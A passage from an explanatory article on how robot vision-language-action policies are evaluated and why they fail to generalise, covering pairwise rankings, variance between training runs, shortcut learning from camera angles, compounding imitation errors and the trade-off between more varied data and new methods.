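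To check the ranking from the pairs, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 episodes. Atreya and colleagues treated the ranking by average progress score as correct. The ranking from the pairs agreed with it significantly better than the ranking from an ordinary evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per policy. The model with task groups did better than plain Bradley-Terry. About 100 pairs, or 200 episodes, were enough for a good ranking, while the ordinary evaluation of seven policies takes 308 episodes.

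The comparison favours RoboArena somewhat, because the "correct" ranking came from the same tasks, scenes and evaluators as its pairwise comparisons, while the ordinary evaluation had to predict results on tasks it never included. The ordinary evaluation's weaker result is still a problem, because users want an evaluation of general-purpose policies to predict performance on tasks outside the test. Seven policies, built on two base models, are also a small sample for judging a ranking method.

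A ranking also doesn't show how often a policy succeeds, so the best of seven policies may still fail most of the time. It can reflect more than task progress, since evaluators often preferred one of two policies with equal progress scores because it moved more quickly or confidently. RoboArena also makes it hard to measure how moving a camera affects a policy, because every scene differs from the last in many ways. *RoboColosseum* (2026) repeats this criticism and adds that RoboArena covers only one type of robot. RoboColosseum's own open competition also uses blind pairwise comparisons, and can give priority to pairs of models whose order is still uncertain.

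### One training run is a sample of one

Most robot evaluations test one trained copy of each policy. Training involves chance too, for example in the network's initial weights and the order of the data, so a second run of the same method may produce a better or worse policy. Barreiros and colleagues write the success rate of a method as

P(success | data) = ∫ P(success | w) × P(w | data) dw

where w is the network's weights. Trials with one policy estimate P(success | w) for a single w. They can show that this copy is better than another copy, but not that the method behind it is better. In terms of the design effect, all the trials belong to one cluster. Barreiros and colleagues did not measure the variation between training runs, because doing so with statistical significance would have been very expensive.

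Reinforcement-learning researchers took up this problem earlier, since their agents' results vary a great deal from run to run and games are easy to rerun. They usually start each run from a different random seed, a number that determines its random choices. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explained how to choose the number of seeds from the size of the effect and the acceptable risk of error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reported that 3 to 10 runs were still usual.

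To test how much the number of runs affects comparisons, researchers trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with two to three hours of play per game. They then drew small sets of runs at random, treating each set as the results of a separate paper. The median score over the games varied so much between sets that published comparisons could easily have come out the other way. For instance, DER was probably better than OTR, although the published scores suggested the opposite. Establishing a true 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs, and a 10% improvement took about 100.

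Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores pooled from all runs and games. Suppose eight normalised scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 8.0. Their mean is 1.35, higher than seven of the eight. The median is 0.4 and depends only on the two middle scores. The interquartile mean is 0.45, the average of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. This average is much less sensitive to one exceptional game than the mean, and varies less between sets of runs than the median.

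They also recommend an interval from the stratified bootstrap. A program redraws the runs within each game at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the score thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With only three runs, this interval tends to be too narrow. The games stay fixed, so the interval describes what new training runs would score on these 26 games, not what the agent would score on others.

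The interquartile mean has a serious drawback for measuring generalisation because it discards the worst quarter of the scores. A policy that fails completely in a quarter of its test environments could have the same interquartile mean as one that does moderately well in those environments. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also showing the whole distribution of scores, which would reveal the difference.

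They advise against significance tests, because researchers too often read "not significant" as "no difference" and "significant" as "important". The Toyota researchers, however, use such tests throughout. Both positions are reasonable. A test helps an evaluator decide whether to continue, but a reader who wants to know how large an improvement is needs an interval for the difference.

Their analysis also covered Procgen, where they found discrepancies in earlier comparisons. Some studies still use few runs, such as Keshari's 2026 Procgen experiments, which used six per game. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to the subject and cites both earlier papers.

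### Where to spend the next trial

Precise comparisons take a lot of computing or robot time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time under the standard protocol. On a robot, detecting a 10-point difference from a 50% success rate takes about 776 trials across the two policies. At five minutes per trial, including resetting the scene, that is about 65 hours.

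Large evaluations are also hard to repeat when an error turns up. After finishing theirs, Barreiros and colleagues discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. Repeating the real-world trials would have cost too much, so they checked the effect in a smaller simulated experiment. Correcting the error made little difference in familiar conditions but improved the model's performance in changed ones. A short pilot can't rule out such errors, but fixing one found at that stage means repeating fewer trials.

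For tests in homes, the best number of trials per home depends on the cost of reaching another one. If a new home costs as much as c trials, a fixed budget gives the most precise success rate with about

m = √(c(1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

trials in each. With ρ = 0.2, ten trials per home are right if renting and preparing a new one costs as much as 25 trials. If it costs only as much as four, the best number is four trials per home, in more homes. The same formula applies to training runs, with c as the cost of one run in trials. Training a large VLA again may cost more than thousands of trials, so testing a single copy can be a sensible choice, as long as the paper limits its claim to that copy.

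Laboratories can also share the work. RoboArena gives evaluators one credit for each pair of policies they test, which they can use to have their own policy compared with another. This takes about as much effort as testing the policy in their own laboratory, but the trials cover many more scenes. Simulation takes even less effort and can narrow the candidates before real trials, although its success rates may differ greatly from those on a robot.

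The precision a comparison needs depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two checkpoints loses little by picking one that is 3 percentage points worse, and can stop after a few dozen trials. A company that claims its robot works in 95% of homes needs far more trials, and most of them should be in homes it hasn't tried yet. A team that can run only 20 trials per policy can still detect a gap of about 40 points, but it should report a smaller gap, such as 14 successes against 10, as unresolved.

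## Which failures recur, and why

Robot policies fail in similar ways across benchmarks. The table lists seven of these failures. The figures in the first two rows are from LIBERO-Plus and include results for ABot-M0, a model that *RoboSeed* (2026) ran on all 10,030 of the benchmark's variants. The example in the last row is from *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

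| What changed | What the policy does wrong | How often | Do newer or larger models do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | Misses objects it normally reaches | OpenVLA fails in 99% of episodes, OpenVLA-OFT in 44% | Unevenly: newer models fail in about 24% to 90% |
| Arm starts in a new pose | Doesn't complete a task it normally can | OpenVLA fails in 97%, OpenVLA-OFT in 68% | Yes: ABot-M0 fails in 39%, ΔWAM in 4% |
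| Object displaced | Reaches for the old place | Five of six models almost always, when two objects swap places | Partly: π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes |
| Another object named | Fetches the scene's usual object | OpenVLA-OFT nearly always | Partly: π0 and π0.5 respond, but go to where the named object used to be |
| Several changes at once | Fails under changes it can handle singly | Twelve models keep about 17% of their success under two changes, 3% under eight | No model leads throughout |
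| Known steps in a new sequence | Doesn't complete the sequence | 9 of 12 models never succeed | π0.5 reaches 22%, but the five largest models score zero |
| Usual cue no longer matches the goal | Skilfully does the wrong task | Three policies, told to put a spoon on a towel, consistently picked up a can | Unclear: large-scale pretraining didn't prevent it |

Progress is clearest when the arm starts in a new pose. *ΔWAM* achieved its result after fine-tuning on the official LIBERO demonstrations, without the large-scale robot pretraining that several rivals had. Results with moved cameras show no such trend. The w²VLA model from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* succeeded in 9.8% of episodes with a moved camera, a fall of 78.8 points. ABot-M0 succeeded in 65.7% of such episodes, compared with about 95% under new lighting and 94% with new backgrounds.

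These camera scores may also overstate the robustness of policies with a wrist camera, since Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did far worse without one. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore hides the wrist view during training and testing, so its scores can't be compared with standard ones.

Model size explains little of the difference in performance on new tasks. In VLA-GAUGE, Xiao and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and seven with 3 billion or fewer. The large models averaged 19.2% on new tasks and the small ones 24.5%. Excluding π0.5 lowers the small models' average to 19.1%, almost the same as the large models'. The models also differ in training data and design, so enlarging a given model might still help.

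### A cue that works only in training

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right action in training but not elsewhere, such as the wall beside the coin in CoinRun. In a robot dataset, it may be the camera angle. If one laboratory films only spoons, always from the left, and another films only cans, always from the right, a policy can identify the task from the angle without using the instruction.

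Xing and colleagues divide what a policy observes into features that matter for the task, u, such as the instruction and the object's position, and features that don't, v, such as the viewpoint. The right action depends only on u. A policy has learned a shortcut if its actions also depend on v, and the opportunity arises when the two are correlated in the training data:

p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) × p_train(v)

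They looked for this problem in Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. They took 27 of its sub-datasets, converted the first image of each episode to a list of features, and measured variety as

diversity = 1 ÷ average of e^(−t × d²)

where d is the distance between the features of two random images from the same sub-dataset, and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. The same formula applied to images from different sub-datasets gives the disparity between them.

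The OXE sub-datasets were far less diverse than common image datasets, with or without captions. Even DROID, which its creators designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. Because the formula is exponential in d², a thousandfold difference in scores doesn't mean a thousand times as many scenes. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset.

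To connect these properties with shortcuts, they use mutual information, I(u, v), which measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about another. They divide it by the average of the two entropies, H, which measure how much each feature varies:

Ī = 2I(u, v) ÷ (H(u) + H(v))

Suppose two equally large sub-datasets share no viewpoints and no tasks, and the two features are independent within each. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset an episode is from, which is exactly one bit of information about the task. The formula becomes

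Ī = 4 ÷ (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets. With one viewpoint and one task in each, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the task. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and Ī falls to one third.

In the second case, the viewpoint still supplies one bit because it rules out half of the tasks. More variety within each sub-dataset makes the shortcut less useful, but removing it requires overlap between the sub-datasets. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on Ī that reaches zero when the sub-datasets share every viewpoint and task. This holds only if the shared values are also about equally common in both. If 99% of one sub-dataset shows spoons from the left and 99% of the other shows cans from the right, with the rare cases mixed in, the two share every viewpoint and task, but the angle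 still nearly always predicts the task.

### Breaking the link with a third object

Xing and colleagues tested the idea in LIBERO's Spatial suite. They removed one bowl so that the position of the other defined the task. One training set paired a range of camera angles with certain bowl positions, and another paired different angles with different positions. For the test, they swapped the pairings. They measured success and also had people score every video 1 if the robot clearly followed the shortcut, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the instructed task, even unsuccessfully.

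Widening the range of angles in each training set, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three models tested, including a pretrained π0. Success rates stayed at zero until the policies had begun to abandon the shortcut. Using more bowl positions helped the two models that received instructions, but not the third, which received only images. The team chose the angles to find where behaviour switches, so the experiments don't show how often real datasets lead policies to rely on the shortcut.

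More variety in training can also lower a policy's success rate. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, dropped to zero when it was trained with ten camera angles, one for each task, instead of two. The extra angles let it use the camera angle as a cue for every task.

The team then fine-tuned π0 on two tasks with a real arm. Each task had its own instruction and target object, and a different camera recorded the demonstrations for each. The test again swapped the cameras between the tasks.

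| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus synthetic images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |
| The same two tasks, plus one with a third object, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |

The third object links the two angles because the policy is trained on the same instruction from both. The percentages are consistent with 20 trials per row, ten for each swapped pairing. If so, the rise from 4 successes to 15 is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.001), but the third object's lead over the synthetic images could well be (p ≈ 0.32). The third object also added demonstrations, so adding the same number without the overlap in angles would show how much the overlap itself contributed.

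Xing and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts policies trained on all of OXE use. Their spoon example may show one, since the can task those policies performed exists in only one sub-dataset. The behaviour resembles the goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun.

### Small mistakes that grow

A policy that has learned no shortcuts can still fail, because small errors compound in imitation learning. If every demonstrator lowers the gripper straight onto a cup, the demonstrations include no examples of correcting a gripper that has drifted a centimetre to the left.

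A simple calculation shows why length matters. Suppose a policy on a familiar path makes an error with probability ε at each of T steps, and never recovers from one. An error at the first step spoils all T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With an error rate ε of 0.1% per step, the limit on the damage is about 5 steps in a 100-step task and 20 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it. If the policy always recovers within k steps, the limit is εTk, where T is the task length. With k = 5, that is half a step in the 100-step task and one step in the 200-step task, so doubling the length only doubles the limit.

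This compounding is hard to observe directly, but some of VLA-GAUGE's single-change tests are consistent with it. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of their normal performance two models, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, kept in 18 scenarios. Depending on the setting, the models kept an average of 30 to 91% when the simulator added noise to the arm's movements, and 14 to 89% when the arm started in a different state. Under changed diffuse lighting, they kept 92 to 103%. Unlike lighting, noise and new starting states push the arm off the demonstrated path. But a large enough disturbance would make any controller fail, and the tests don't separate the first error from its consequences.

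One obvious remedy is to record people correcting mistakes, ideally starting from positions the policy itself has reached. Another is reinforcement learning, which trains the policy from the states its own errors produce. In Liu and colleagues' pick-and-place experiments, policies trained with reinforcement learning handled new starting positions better than those trained by imitation, which supports the second remedy.

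### The right object, the wrong movement

In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured at which stage attempts fail. Their benchmark, INT-ACT, has 50 simulated tasks, most of the form "put the carrot on the plate". Some use objects absent from the fine-tuning data, some have harder instructions, and some add distracting objects. Each model attempted each task three times from each of 24 layouts.

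Fang and colleagues counted an attempt as showing the right intention if the gripper came close to the correct object at any moment. They also recorded whether the robot grasped the object and whether it finished the task. The last two columns show how often a robot that approached the right object went on to succeed, calculated as success divided by intention.

| Model | Right intention, % | Grasp, % | Success, % | Success ÷ intention, original tasks | Success ÷ intention, all tasks |
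|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, without robot pretraining | 89.5 | 66.7 | 48.9 | 68% | 55% |
| π0, fine-tuned from the released model | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 | 48% | 36% |
| Magma | 85.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 | 30% | 25% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6 | 41.3 | 21.5 | 40% | 31% |
| Octo Base | 41.5 | 14.1 | 2.4 | 11% | 6% |

Fang and colleagues call the difference between the first and third columns of figures the "intention-action gap". They conclude that pretraining on images and text gives a policy a general idea of what to do but not the ability to do it reliably.

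Much of that gap was already present on the original, simpler tasks, where the fine-tuned π0 approached the right object 99% of the time but succeeded in only 47.6% of attempts. New conditions made every model's already weak execution worse. The intention measure is also easy to satisfy. It requires only one close approach, and the original scenes contain just the object and its destination, so a policy has little else to approach.

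Other results are better evidence that perception and movement interfere with each other. When only the destination was replaced, such as the plate with a keyboard, the rate at which some models grasped the same object changed by as much as 40%, although the grasp should be identical. Models also grasped a drinks can more often than a carrot, although carrots were common in the fine-tuning data and the can was absent from it. An object's shape may matter more than whether the policy has seen it.

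Training π0 on paraphrased instructions stopped unfamiliar verbs from affecting whether it approached the right object, which it did in 98.6% of attempts with or without them. But these verbs still lowered its success rate from 56.6% to 45.1%.

The fine-tuned π0 showed the right intention far less often when two difficulties coincided. It did so in 82.9% of attempts with distracting objects and in 89.5% with instructions that required common sense, such as "rabbit's favorite vegetables" for a carrot, but in only 38.9% with both. If each difficulty had reduced the rate by the same proportion as it did alone, the rate with both would have been about 75%, though this estimate is rough because the task sets differ somewhat. The case studies show that the robot often went for the wrong object when a toy rabbit was on the table.

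### Which variety helps

If narrow data causes these failures, it is important to know which features a dataset should vary. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) ranked these features in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*. They tested a policy with RT-1's architecture on picking up six objects, with two trials per object in each new setting.

| Change | Success | Trials |
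|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 12 |
| Background | 88.9% | 36 |
| Lighting | 83.3% | 24 |
| Distracting objects | 80.6% | 36 |
| Table texture | 52.8% | 36 |
| Camera direction | 45.8% | 24 |

With so few trials, the order of the first three changes could be chance, but table texture and camera direction were clearly harder. The training data had many different backgrounds but only one camera direction, which probably explains part of the ranking. Camera changes are still a problem for models in 2026, but new table textures, which LIBERO-Plus counts as background changes, now do little harm to most strong models.

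Xie and colleagues also built a simulator, Factor World, to vary the number of training environments. Increasing that number from 5 to 100 reduced the largest generalisation gap from about 40 points to less than 10. On the real robot, demonstrations of quite different tasks, such as opening a fridge, made picking more robust. A policy trained mostly on such demonstrations did about as well under most changes as one trained on the same amount of picking-related data alone. With new distracting objects, however, it succeeded in 44% of trials, compared with 75% for the policy trained only on picking-related data.

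Most pairs of changes in Factor World were no harder than the harder of the two alone, which seems to contradict LIBERO-Plus, where every pair did more damage than expected. The real-robot results can't settle the matter, because a new table texture with a new background gave 55.6% success, only one or two trials away from the 51% predicted by multiplying the separate effects. VLA-GAUGE's low scores for combined changes don't directly contradict Factor World either, because those combinations were chosen for being damaging.

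*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how fast variety pays off outside the simulator. Its team collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 robot trials, most of them on pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat. They trained policies on 1 to 32 environments, each with its own object, and tested them in eight new environments with new objects. The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law:

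1 − score = β × X^α

where X is the number of pairs of environment and object, and α is negative. More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations in total, or 50 per pair.

The team then applied this recipe to folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new environments. Each policy does a single task, so the experiment doesn't test instructions or new sequences of steps. Results also varied between environments, with a standard deviation of 19 points for pouring water, which averaged 85%.

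The power law also implies that reducing the remaining failures could take much more data. On the mouse task, the score was 0.93 with 32 pairs, and the fitted curve predicts that reaching 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, about 37 times as many. The team didn't test this prediction, and each curve is fitted to six points.

Later work supports the value of variety but suggests that more robot data does not always help. π0.5 improved as its training data covered more homes, even with the amount of data held fixed. In INT-ACT, however, the version of π0 trained on large robot datasets did worse than the version that started from a vision-language model and saw only the benchmark's own robot data. This may be due to how the team fine-tuned it, but Xing and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that adding more fragmented data can make a policy rely more on shortcuts.

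### More varied data or a different method

The best argument for data is that the right kind has often worked. Training on altered camera views removed 84% of OpenVLA-OFT's camera failures, adding a third object to the training data ended π0's reliance on the viewpoint, and one afternoon of recording produced a policy that folds towels in new rooms. The remaining failures may simply reflect gaps in current datasets. Laboratories seldom record the same tasks, and few demonstrations start from an awkward pose. Collectors may not need to record every combination of changes if most pairs are no harder than the harder change alone.

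If this explanation is right, each failure should become less common as the relevant feature varies more in training, with the model unchanged, and no failure rate should level off far above zero. The features have to vary independently, so that none becomes a cue for another.

Models that learned from the same demonstrations have failed differently, which supports those who favour a change of method. ΔWAM gives more weight in training to the errors most closely tied to the robot's actions, and it nearly eliminated failures from new starting poses. In w²VLA, a planner simplifies the instruction before passing it to the part that computes movements, so rewording never reaches that part. w²VLA scored 18.3 points higher on LIBERO-Plus than OTTER, a model of similar size and design. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also reports beating earlier models on LIBERO-Plus after training only on standard LIBERO data.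 Adding more kitchens to a dataset also doesn't show a model how to recover from mistakes if every demonstration is flawless.

On this reading, more varied training data should eventually stop reducing some failures, especially where the task requires recovery or a new sequence of steps. A different architecture or training objective should then reduce those failures without new data.

For camera changes and shortcuts, the evidence is stronger for improving the training data than for changing the method. ΔWAM still fails in 39% of episodes with a moved camera and w²VLA in 90%, and the w²VLA paper predicts that larger and more diverse datasets will help with displaced objects. For new starting poses, changes in method have so far helped more. But newer models differ in their pretraining, so a better score after identical fine-tuning may still be due to the pretraining data. For new sequences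 of steps, neither approach has helped much yet.

A direct test of whether these failures come from the data or the method would train two methods with the same pretraining, each once on a narrow set of demonstrations and once on a varied set of the same size. The test conditions would include a moved camera, a push to the arm halfway through, and familiar steps in a new order. If the failures come from narrow data, both methods should improve by similar amounts with the varied set. If only one method learns to recover from the push, fixing that failure requires a change of method.
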